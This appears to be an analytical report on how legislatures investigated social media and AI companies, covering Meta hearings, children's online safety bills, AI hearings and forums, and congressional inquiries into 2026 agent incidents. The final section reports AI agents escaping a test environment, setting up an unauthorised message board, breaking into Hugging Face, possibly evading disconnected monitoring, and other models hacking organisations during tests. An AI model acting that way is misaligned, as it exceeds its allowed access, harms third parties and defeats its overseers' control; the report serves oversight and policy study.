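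The Justice Department and the FTC had been investigating since 2019 with compulsory powers of their own, so the subcommittee can't simply be credited with these cases, even though the government sued Google two weeks after the report. The subcommittee's clearest influence was through Khan, who became chair of the FTC in June 2021. She revived the case against Facebook after a judge had dismissed the first complaint, and sued Amazon over many of the practices the report had described.

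To win its case against Meta, the FTC had to show that the company held a monopoly at the time of the trial. The judge concluded that Meta did not, because people had moved much of their time to TikTok and YouTube. The 2012 emails were good evidence of why Zuckerberg wanted Instagram, but they could not show what the market was like thirteen years later.

### What an insider's documents added

Members of Congress had asked Facebook about its effect on children before any internal research became public. At a House hearing in March 2021, Zuckerberg said that research showed social apps could benefit mental health. In August, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked the company in writing whether its own research had found harm to young people. Facebook's six-page reply did not include its studies.

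Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied thousands of pages from the company's internal network. The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on them in September 2021, and on October 5 she testified before a Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. Instagram's researchers had written in a 2019 presentation, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In another study, 13 percent of British teenagers and 6 percent of American teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram.

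The researchers asked teenagers what they thought Instagram did to them, and their answers cannot establish that Instagram caused a problem. Some of the studies were small, and the "one in three" figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook pointed out that for 11 of 12 problems, such as loneliness and sadness, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Some of the company's research did report benefits, so Zuckerberg's answer in March was not exactly false.

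Still, the documents gave senators information that questioning had not. They learned that Facebook had studied the question repeatedly, that its own staff found some of the results alarming, and that managers had rejected changes employees proposed. After Haugen handed over the presentations, senators could ask for a particular study by name. Facebook also paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13 shortly before she testified.

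The documents also had effects outside Congress. In November 2021 a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram, and in October 2023 dozens of states sued Meta. Four of them had begun a trial in California when, on August 26, 2026, 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia announced a settlement. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, restrict teenagers' use at night and accept an independent auditor (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Haugen and the Wall Street Journal deserve more of the credit than the subcommittee, because the attorneys general could read the newspaper's articles before the hearing took place.

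In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, who had worked on global policy at Meta, told senators that the company had developed censorship tools to please the Chinese government and had let advertisers reach teenagers when they felt vulnerable. Meta called her testimony false. In September two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had blocked or altered research on children who used its virtual reality headsets. Sattizahn said a manager had ordered the deletion of a recording in which a German teenager described adults propositioning the teenager's younger brother. Meta called the claims nonsense and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022.

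Much of this rested on witnesses' recollection, though the researchers had also given Congress documents. The researchers' main claim was that after Haugen's disclosures, the company had managed its research so that it was less likely to produce written evidence of harm. If that is right, the success of one inquiry made the next one harder, and lawmakers would need to set rules on what companies must study, as well as have the power to see the results.

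### Changing a draft bill in Britain

After an inquiry into "fake news", a House of Commons committee called for social media regulation, and the British government promised it shortly afterward in a 2019 policy paper. The government published a draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021. The draft required platforms to assess and reduce risks from illegal content and from content harmful to children, under the supervision of Ofcom, the communications regulator. A committee of both Houses, chaired by Damian Collins, took evidence from more than 50 witnesses, including Haugen, and reported that December.

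As with the embryo bill of 2007, the final text followed some of the committee's advice but not all of it.

| The committee's recommendation | The Online Safety Act 2023 |
|---|---|
| Cover fraudulent paid advertisements | Included, for the largest platforms and search engines |
| Make all pornography sites keep children out | Included |
| Create offences such as sending unwanted sexual images, encouraging self-harm, and sending flashing images to people with epilepsy | Included |
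| Name the most serious offences in the bill itself | Included |
| Make a senior manager liable for repeated safety failures | Partly: managers can face prosecution over certain failures |
| Replace the broad duties on legal content that harms adults | Parliament removed them, and large platforms must offer users tools to filter some content |
| Give independent researchers access to data | A report by Ofcom first; a 2025 law lets ministers create a right of access |
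| Set up an ombudsman for complaints | Left out |
| Create a permanent joint committee on digital regulation | Left out |

The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had already proposed several of the offences, and consumer groups had campaigned for the rules on scam advertisements. But the committee put these ideas into a single report while ministers still had time to redraft the bill, and the government adopted several of them in the version it introduced in March 2022. In January 2023, Conservative backbenchers forced the government to go further on managers' liability.

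The Act gives Ofcom lasting powers to demand information, inspect companies and fine them up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue. Platforms must keep written assessments of the risks they pose to children. Those duties took effect in 2025, and many sites began to check users' ages, which drew complaints about privacy and free expression. Britain now collects information about companies routinely, but MPs and peers have no dedicated committee to read it.

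### Why American children's bills stalled

Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, known as KOSA, in February 2022, four months after Haugen testified. Senators kept holding hearings, and in January 2024 they summoned five technology executives to one on child sexual exploitation. The Senate passed a package containing KOSA that July by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2025.

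The new bill had 76 co-sponsors in the 100-member Senate by June 2026, but the House had written its own version, the KIDS Act, and the two chambers disagreed about the central obligation. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) compares the two bills. The Senate bill would impose a "duty of care", a legal obligation to prevent harms to minors, including eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. The House bill would require "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms: violent threats, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception.

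Most of what Haugen had disclosed about teenagers therefore concerned harms that the House left off its list. The legal reason is that a platform required to prevent anxiety or eating disorders may have to decide which lawful posts could make a reader anxious, and critics argue that such a duty would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. NetChoice, an industry group, thought both bills had this weakness but preferred the House's. Free-speech organisations objected to the House bill as well. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that platforms would end up checking everyone's age to avoid liability.

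Another dispute was over whether federal law should override state law, an issue that had also helped to kill the DNA bills in 1978. The House committee rewrote its bill to allow stricter state laws. The committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, called the result "a floor, not the ceiling". Senator Maria Cantwell still thought that companies, which had just lost cases in New Mexico and California, could use the bill to get lawsuits thrown out. The White House was reluctant to regulate technology companies and wanted to override some state laws on AI.

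On June 29, 2026, the House passed its bill by 267 votes to 117 (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). That was 11 votes more than the bill needed under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting. Blumenthal had already called the House's revised text "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). The approved version would require "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors (MediaPost, *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills*, 2026).

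On November 5, 45 attorneys general urged Congress to pass the Senate's version of KOSA, arguing that it would set a lasting standard for the whole industry, while the settlement with Meta covered one company for a limited term (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Effort*, 2026). The same month, senators were trying to attach a different bill to the annual defence law. That bill would make it easier for victims of child sexual abuse to sue platforms that had knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026). Neither KOSA nor the KIDS Act had become law by then, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the two chambers agree on a text first. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and will control them in the next Congress.

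Hearings could do little about these obstacles. By 2022 few members of either party doubted that social media harmed some children, so more testimony about harm mostly confirmed what they already believed. The open questions were which speech the government may regulate, who may sue, and how far states may go, and bereaved parents and embarrassed executives could not answer them. The committees holding the hearings also often lacked power over the legislation. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee spent much of the 2025–26 Congress on harm to children online, but the power to advance KOSA belonged to the Commerce Committee in the Senate and Energy and Commerce in the House.

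Congress has passed narrower laws. In 2018, after a Senate investigation of the classified-advertising site Backpage, Congress let victims of sex trafficking sue websites in more cases. In 2025 it required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours if the person shown had not agreed to their publication. Each law dealt with one kind of content that almost nobody defended. States have gone further. In September 2026 California's governor signed 13 bills on children's online safety, including one that bars platforms from offering autoplay and personalised feeds to users under 16.

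### The four questions

| Case | What was new to lawmakers? | How did they get it? | What did they use it for? | What was still running years later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg hearings, 2018 | Details of data sharing, and a corrected statement about Cambridge Analytica | Short rounds of questions, then written answers | Little that anyone can trace to them | No oversight that Congress created; the FTC's order had a separate origin |
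| Senate Intelligence Committee, 2017–19 | The scale of Russian activity on Instagram, and its audiences | Company data that two outside teams analysed | A committee report and a law on foreign influence | A federal centre, until the administration moved to dismantle it in 2025 |
| House antitrust investigation, 2019–20 | Internal emails, and accounts from sellers and developers | Documents, interviews and hearings | Bills, of which two minor ones passed; Khan took the work to the FTC | Higher merger fees and states' choice of court |
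| Haugen and later Meta witnesses, 2021–25 | Internal studies of teenagers, and claims that Meta later suppressed research | Insiders' documents and testimony | KOSA, which stalled; states also investigated | Meta's settlement with the states, including an auditor |
| UK joint committee, 2021 | Gaps in the draft, and expert views on how to fill them | Evidence on a published text | To widen the bill before its introduction | Ofcom's powers and companies' risk assessments |

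Haugen's documents did the most to change what lawmakers knew. The British committee contributed to the strongest lasting oversight, but the government there already intended to legislate. In the United States, the duties that have outlasted these inquiries came mainly from regulators and state lawsuits, and they apply to a single company for a limited time.

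## What did legislatures learn about AI from hearings, forums and task forces?

Senators began their AI hearings in 2023 by admitting that Congress had acted too late on social media. This time they wanted to understand the technology before it did serious harm. Companies were willing to testify, and OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT only in November 2022, was already asking for regulation. But it was much harder to get companies to disclose anything they had not already chosen to make public.

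### The companies asked for rules

On May 16, 2023, Blumenthal opened a Judiciary subcommittee hearing with a recording that sounded like him, then revealed that software had cloned his voice and ChatGPT had written the words. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) lists three witnesses who testified under oath: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry. Senators had seven minutes each, two more than they had with Zuckerberg.

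Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three specific reforms. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, safety tests that would check, among other things, whether a model can copy itself and escape, and independent audits. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs, and an agency that could recall products. Montgomery preferred rules for high-risk uses and opposed a new agency. It was useful for senators to learn that the industry disagreed about regulation, but these answers were proposals, not facts about the models.

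Senators could not check most of the factual answers. Altman testified that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, which the company had already announced. He also told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI. A year later Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said Altman had never told the board that he owned the company's start-up investment fund. OpenAI said he had no financial interest in the fund. His answer to Kennedy may have been accurate, but it left out his ownership of the fund, which no senator knew to ask about.

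Marcus, another witness, drew out one of the more revealing answers. When Blumenthal asked Altman for his biggest nightmare, Altman talked about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman had not answered and doubted that employment was his worst fear. Blumenthal asked again, and Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Because the hearing was public, anyone could also see that Altman had changed his position when he told another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

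The hearing was the first in a series of six. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all 15 hours of testimony and argues that senators adopted three beliefs from the industry: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead. Senators also dropped the witnesses' caveats. Altman had said that AI systems could not yet help cure cancer, but at the next hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

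Leach's examples do not show who influenced whom. Blumenthal and Durbin both praised AI's potential in May before any witness spoke. The largest estimate of its benefits, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned about its dangers. Leach also writes that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but the study's appendix lists 21. The ten include two academics with industry ties, Marcus and Yoshua Bengio. Without them, industry still supplied eight of the 21 witnesses, or 38 percent, while corporations supplied 8.9 percent of witnesses across all congressional hearings since 1960. Leach counted witnesses but did not measure how long each spoke.

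### Finding out what went into the models

Marcus complained to the senators that outsiders did not know what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Altman to commit not to train on musicians' work without their consent. He replied that Jukebox, the song generator she had mentioned, was a research release and not a product, and that creators deserved control over their work. Then her time ran out. Because she had asked for a commitment, Altman could avoid making it without disclosing what OpenAI had already done.

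In July 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began an inquiry into large language models, the systems behind chatbots. OpenAI said in its written evidence that training leading models without copyrighted material would be "impossible". Newspapers treated this as an admission when they noticed it in January 2024, but OpenAI had volunteered the statement as part of a legal argument.

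The House of Lords committee report *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024) argued that the government had a duty to act on copyright and could not wait for the courts. Peers also warned of regulatory capture, because companies that release their models openly and companies that keep them closed each wanted rules that suited their own business. Earlier, when the committee questioned the AI minister, its chair told him that ministers had stressed AI's opportunities in March 2023 but shifted towards safety once they had set up a taskforce, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

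In reply, ministers promised more talks between AI companies and copyright owners but no new law. The committee's chair, Tina Stowell, called their record on copyright inadequate. Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records the debate that November, after a change of government. One member repeated the committee's call for mandatory safety tests on high-risk models. In 2025 the Lords fought for months to make AI companies disclose which works they had used, but the resulting Act only requires ministers to publish reports on the subject.

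The Australian Senate's inquiry into AI learned that Meta had trained its AI on Australians' public posts. At a hearing on September 11, 2024, Senator Tony Sheldon asked Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy director, whether the company had used posts going back to 2007, and she denied it. Senator David Shoebridge then said that Meta had taken every public photo and text since 2007 unless people had made their posts private. Claybaugh replied, "Correct." She also confirmed that Meta used photos of children if adults had posted them publicly, and that Australians could not opt out as Europeans could.

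Shoebridge succeeded where Blackburn had not because he asked a yes-or-no question about something Meta had already done, and because his witness worked on the subject every day. Meta had previously said that it trained on public posts, but the hearing revealed how far back those posts went and how Meta treated Australians.

That November the committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI that would also cover general-purpose models. In December 2025 the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws. A second committee, drawn from both houses, made more than 40 recommendations in its final report in November 2026, including a new safety regulator and payments to copyright owners, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

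### The AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought that hearings built around senators' questions would not work for AI. He wanted experts "talking to one another" while senators and staff listened, according to VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings*. He and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young held nine closed AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) reported that Schumer planned for the first to last at least six hours. Only the four hosts could ask questions, and other senators could not speak.

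The guests that day included Altman, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, as well as the head of the AFL-CIO trade union federation and Deb Raji, an expert on auditing algorithms. Schumer told reporters afterwards that he had asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. The question was so broad that their agreement gave senators little guidance.

Most of what outsiders know about the discussions at the US Senate's AI Insight Forums comes from participants' accounts. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, counted 127 attendees at the first seven forums, 13 of them from trade unions. The ninth forum, on national security, had 21 guests, nearly all from or close to the technology and defence industries. Several asked the government to make "big bets" on AI. Matthew Biggs, the only union leader present, objected that they were talking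 about billions of taxpayers' dollars.

The eighth forum dealt with extreme risks. Schumer gave each of the 17 guests up to 30 seconds to estimate the probabilities of disaster and of a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. Russell told Miller that several people said zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. If he was right, senators learned something about how far to trust their advisers. But there is no public list of who said what, so nobody outside the room can check this.

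In May 2024 the four hosts published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees. That Congress ended without providing the money or passing a general AI law. Schumer's party lost its Senate majority in the November election, and the forums left no committee or reporting duty to continue the work.

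### Were the closed sessions more candid?

Without cameras, members have less reason to grandstand, and witnesses may admit doubts. Young said he was "frankly a little surprised" by how little the participants disagreed about the government's role. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was encouraged that senators took catastrophic risk seriously enough to discuss it. The majority leader asked participants for the odds of disaster, which he might have hesitated to do on television.

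But the forums did not go into more depth than the hearings. The six public hearings that Leach studied gave 21 witnesses an average of about 43 minutes each, including the senators' questions. The eighth forum had two hours for 17 guests, or about seven minutes each. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* noted that chief executives' prepared remarks did little to help lawmakers explore the issues. Schumer acknowledged at the second forum that participants had not covered every topic in as much detail as they wanted (Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate's Second AI Insight Forum*). Attendance also fell, from thirteen senators at Altman's hearing to six, including the hosts, at any point in the eighth forum.

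The mix of guests probably also made participants less candid. A company is unlikely to reveal a security flaw or an unreleased product in front of its rivals, its critics and a union leader. Participants therefore had many of the same reasons for caution as at a public hearing, and the public got no transcript.

A public record also lets lawmakers hold witnesses to what they said. In 2024 Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to Altman about reports that OpenAI had discouraged employees from raising concerns. They contrasted those reports with his public statements, including his Senate testimony that regulation was essential. They mentioned the forums only to note that he had taken part.

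Some information needs to stay private. In December 2025 Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told a House hearing that companies needed "good and quick and sensitive channels" for reporting new threats, according to Axios' *Congress wakes up to AI cyber threat* (2025). But Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, argued on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation that the government classifies too much and protects its suppliers' commercial information too broadly, which hides risks from Congress. The House antitrust staff had found a better compromise by interviewing people privately and then publishing a report.

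### Former employees, parents and hackers

People who have left a company can be candid in public, though they may face legal or career risks. On September 17, 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from Toner; William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, a policy adviser (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account, reports that the witnesses stressed it was not too late to influence the technology. A year earlier, an executive from the chip maker Nvidia had told the same subcommittee that the "genie" was already out of the bottle.

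Saunders (2024), who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, said in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that for long periods weak security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4 (The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*). Another former employee had already criticised OpenAI's security, but Saunders was more specific about which models were exposed and how many people could have taken them. An investigator could check this claim against the company's access records, unlike his better-known prediction that AGI might plausibly arrive within three years. In May 2025 Senator Charles Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and the insiders' testimony had illustrated the need for such protection.

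A year after Saunders testified, another Judiciary subcommittee, which Hawley chaired, heard from parents who blamed chatbots for harming their children. Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia had each lost a teenage son to suicide. Raine said that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with his son Adam, six times as often as Adam had. The figure came from chat logs, which are better evidence than a parent's memory, but it could not by itself prove that the chatbot caused his death. Both parents had already sued, and most of their evidence was in their court filings. A third parent, who testified as Jane Doe, told her family's story publicly for the first time.

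Senators also discussed internal Meta guidelines, revealed by Reuters a month earlier, that had permitted the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Hawley said that Meta had declined to send an executive. On the day of the hearing, OpenAI announced plans to estimate users' ages and restrict what ChatGPT would say to teenagers. The next month, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Journalists and plaintiffs had found most of the facts, but the hearing gave OpenAI a deadline for responding to them and gave senators an occasion to legislate.

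Legislators learned about AI-enabled cyberattacks mainly from a developer. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model to automate much of an operation against about 30 organisations. At the House hearing that December, members could question Graham about the report, which was already public. Representative Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the subcommittees, called the session "such an exploratory exercise" for members who were not experts. Representative Andy Ogles suggested that his subcommittee might form a working group with the industry, which would have depended on companies continuing to volunteer what they knew.

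Party conflict could also displace discussion of AI. The House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a June hearing on how agencies use AI. None of the five witnesses worked for a frontier AI developer. Before any of them spoke, the senior Democrat moved to subpoena Musk about his role in the Trump administration. The chair suspended proceedings while members argued about the vote and the absence of Republican colleagues.

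### Who can test the models?

British committees have examined AI for longer, and the government has to answer their reports. In April 2018 a Lords select committee advised against a general AI law, proposed five ethical principles and recommended leaving regulation to existing bodies. The government broadly agreed and pointed to advisory bodies it had already announced. In December 2020 another Lords committee reviewed what had happened since, which few legislatures do. The government's 2023 policy paper also relied on existing regulators and five principles, but other countries and international bodies had published similar lists by then, so the Lords deserve only part of the credit.

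The House of Commons science committee began an inquiry into AI governance in October 2022. Its interim report of August 2023 urged ministers to announce a narrow AI bill that autumn. The government replied that it did not want to legislate too early, and no bill appeared. At an international summit in Britain in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release. The committee later examined the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

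In May 2024 the committee reported that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models and asked the next government to name any company that had refused, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. Politico had reported the problem a month earlier, so the committee mainly gave it official weight. The committee said its conclusions applied to whoever won the general election, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. Parliament dissolved two days after the report was published, so the MPs could no longer follow it up as a committee.

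Two and a half years later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found the same gap. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) explains that the renamed AI Security Institute still depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee access to models before release. The committee calls for a legal power instead. Companies had given the institute enough access to make it respected worldwide, but a company could still withdraw that access just when its model became more dangerous.

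The House of Commons committee arranged its first evidence session well. On October 13, 2026, MPs heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The institute and senior officials came last, according to the UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). In the US Senate, Altman's former employee testified sixteen months after he did, and Altman was not there to respond.

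A second Westminster committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, also studied AI in 2026. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) reported in September that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that large developers can pass liability to the smaller organisations that use their systems. Its examples included software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. The business committee's November report cites evidence from its earlier inquiry into AI and work, whose last panel, in July, consisted of three ministers (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026, published under the committee's earlier name). Each committee could go deeper into its own subject, but ministers received separate sets of recommendations about the same technology.

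### Should there be a select committee on AI?

The House of Representatives tried to coordinate its work on AI in February 2024, when party leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who both have degrees in computer science or engineering, led it. In December 2024 the members unanimously adopted a report with more than 80 recommendations. The report summarised what experts already knew, so its contribution was agreement between the parties.

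The task force's report also dated quickly. In *AI isn’t just standing by. It’s doing things — without guardrails*, Lieu admits that the task force did not discuss general-purpose AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, because they "weren't really a thing yet". In January 2025, a month after the report, OpenAI released an agent that could operate a web browser, which Lieu later used to submit the article. The report of Germany's AI commission had similarly become dated when ChatGPT appeared two years after it.

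Lieu wants the House to replace the task force with a select committee that could put witnesses under oath, hold public hearings and employ its own staff. OpenAI's engineers must have been working on their agent while the task force was finishing its report. A committee whose staff regularly questioned companies about unreleased products might have heard about it, particularly if the committee also had subpoena power. Lieu also argues that Congress should at least require large developers to disclose their safety tests and results, and a select committee could read those disclosures year after year.

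But existing committees already have some of these powers. Blumenthal's subcommittee, for example, swore in Altman and questioned him in public. A new committee would mainly add continuity, a remit covering the whole subject, and staff, whose value would depend on whether the committee could hire people with technical expertise. A select committee in Congress usually cannot advance legislation, so its members might learn a great deal and then have to persuade the Energy and Commerce Committee to act. The same weakness limited the Judiciary hearings on children's safety. If the House gave a select committee control over AI bills, the committee might become as attached to the AI industry as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy became to the nuclear industry.

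The European Parliament's experience suggests that a committee without legislative power can still influence a law. Its special committee on AI, which sat from 2020 to 2022, could only make recommendations. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, while the committee was still working, so the committee did not originate the law. But the committee's chair, Dragoș Tudorache, used what he had learned there when he co-led the Parliament's work on the Act, which became law in 2024. Lina Khan similarly took what she had learned on the House antitrust staff to the FTC.

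*MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda* (Legree, 2026) reported on December 1 that Canadian MPs from several parties were interested in a standing committee on AI. MPs were already busy studying AI's effects on different industries and groups. Unlike a task force, a standing committee could continue its work after issuing a report.

### The four questions

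| Case | What was new to lawmakers? | How did they get it? | What did they use it for? | What was still running later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman hearing, 2023 | Little beyond the companies' disagreement about a new agency | Sworn public testimony | A draft licensing framework, which did not become law | Nothing, though others could quote the transcript |
| AI Insight Forums, 2023 | Little that outsiders can confirm | Closed discussions | The 2024 roadmap | Nothing that clearly came from them |
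| Former insiders, 2024 | Details of weak security at OpenAI | Testimony from a former employee | Support for protecting whistleblowers | No oversight that came from the hearing |
| House task force, 2024 | Agreement between the parties, but few new facts | Meetings with experts | Recommendations | Nothing, because the task force ended |
| Chatbot and cyberattack hearings, 2025 | One family's account, and some detail on known attacks | Public testimony | A bill on AI companions | No oversight that came from the hearings |
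| Lords inquiries, 2018 and 2024 | OpenAI's statement that it needed copyrighted material | Published written evidence | Arguments for a copyright law in 2025 | The 2020 follow-up was a single check |
| Commons inquiry, 2022–24 | Official confirmation that the institute lacked access to some models | Evidence from officials and companies | Little at the time; MPs raised the gap again in 2026 | The institute, which already existed and still relies on voluntary access |
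| Australian Senate, 2024 | How far back Meta had used Australians' public posts | Follow-up questions in public | A proposed AI law, which the government did not adopt | A second inquiry, which reported in 2026 |
| European Parliament, 2020–22 | A broad survey of AI policy | Hearings and reports | Its chair helped lead work on the AI Act | The Act's duties, which the Commission had proposed |

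## How did legislators investigate the AI agent incidents of 2026, and what did they learn?

The House task force had not discussed AI agents when it finished its report in December 2024. Nineteen months later, agents running on OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment where their hacking ability was being tested. They reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. The incident, which OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026, gave Congress a specific failure to investigate, as Three Mile Island had. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three other organisations during tests.

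### The first letters

Members of Congress reacted within days. At a hearing the following week, Senator Cantwell discussed the break-in and the case for federal testing with an expert from Vanderbilt University, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Six House members from both parties proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

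In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to keep all material connected with the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). This was a sensible first step because investigators would need the logs. The officials still knew little about what had happened. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, but the main agent ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

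House Democrats wrote three letters in August 2026. In the first, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), 19 members asked Speaker Mike Johnson on August 10 to schedule open hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath and the public would also hear from independent experts. Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui led another letter, to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which had 29 signatures. A letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had 22. Some members may have signed both.

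House Democrats asked OpenAI how it had monitored its agents during testing and whether the agents had evaded its safety controls. According to The Jerusalem Post, they cited a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. They also asked Anthropic what protocols it had introduced since its own incidents. The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that independent testers had traced three breaches to a single testing vendor, which suggests that the vendor's arrangements may have been as much at fault as the models.

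These were good questions because they concerned what the companies had already done. But the signers were in the minority party and could not make anyone answer, and Johnson controlled whether the House would press the matter.

### What OpenAI published, and who checked it

*A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the dates in the account OpenAI published on August 26. The first entry appeared on May 12 on a message board that agents had set up without permission. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet, but did not understand what this implied. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed its cybersecurity tests in July, and the agents soon had the message board running again. They found and used a way into Hugging Face between July 10 and 12. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual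 activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

The late-May observation resembles the ignored warning before the Three Mile Island accident, but the Kemeny commission had to find that warning in the manufacturer's papers, whereas OpenAI volunteered the late-May observation. In its account, OpenAI does not say who decided to resume testing or what they had been told about the message board.

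On the same day, three outside researchers published a 91-page report on the incident. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Platformer reported that they had worked on it over six days in July and August, and that OpenAI had no legal duty to make so much public. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* records that the report's title began "Brief independent investigation", which acknowledged its limited scope.

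The review was brief for the amount of material involved. METR later put the agents' traffic on the message board at more than 70,000 messages and files. To read everything in six days, the three reviewers would each have had to read nearly 3,900 items a day, so they presumably relied on samples or software. Their review was still the only outside check on OpenAI's account that used the company's own material, and OpenAI had decided to allow it.

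In September, six research groups outside the company said the agents had also used at least ten other undisclosed sites, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Their finding suggests that the August account was incomplete, although it was detailed about Hugging Face.

### Hawley's sixteen questions

The first formal investigation came from an unlikely Senate subcommittee, the one responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Its chair, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Altman on September 10 with 16 questions about the break-in and OpenAI's response. He asked for answers by October 1 and for a wide range of documents, including internal policies (Solender and Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*).

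Hawley, relying on OpenAI's own August account, called it "reckless" that the company had not acted more drastically once researchers knew that agents were misbehaving. He also complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details from the account. Redactions at least show investigators where to look, unlike Altman's omission of his start-up fund in 2023.

Other senators made separate requests. Blumenthal had written to Altman the day before with a deadline of September 24, according to TechSpot's midian182 in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information needed to judge the risks of its models. Unlike a letter to a senator's office, this would have put the evidence before people with the skills to interpret it. ABC News' *Senators from both parties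 question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, told the senators that the company had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

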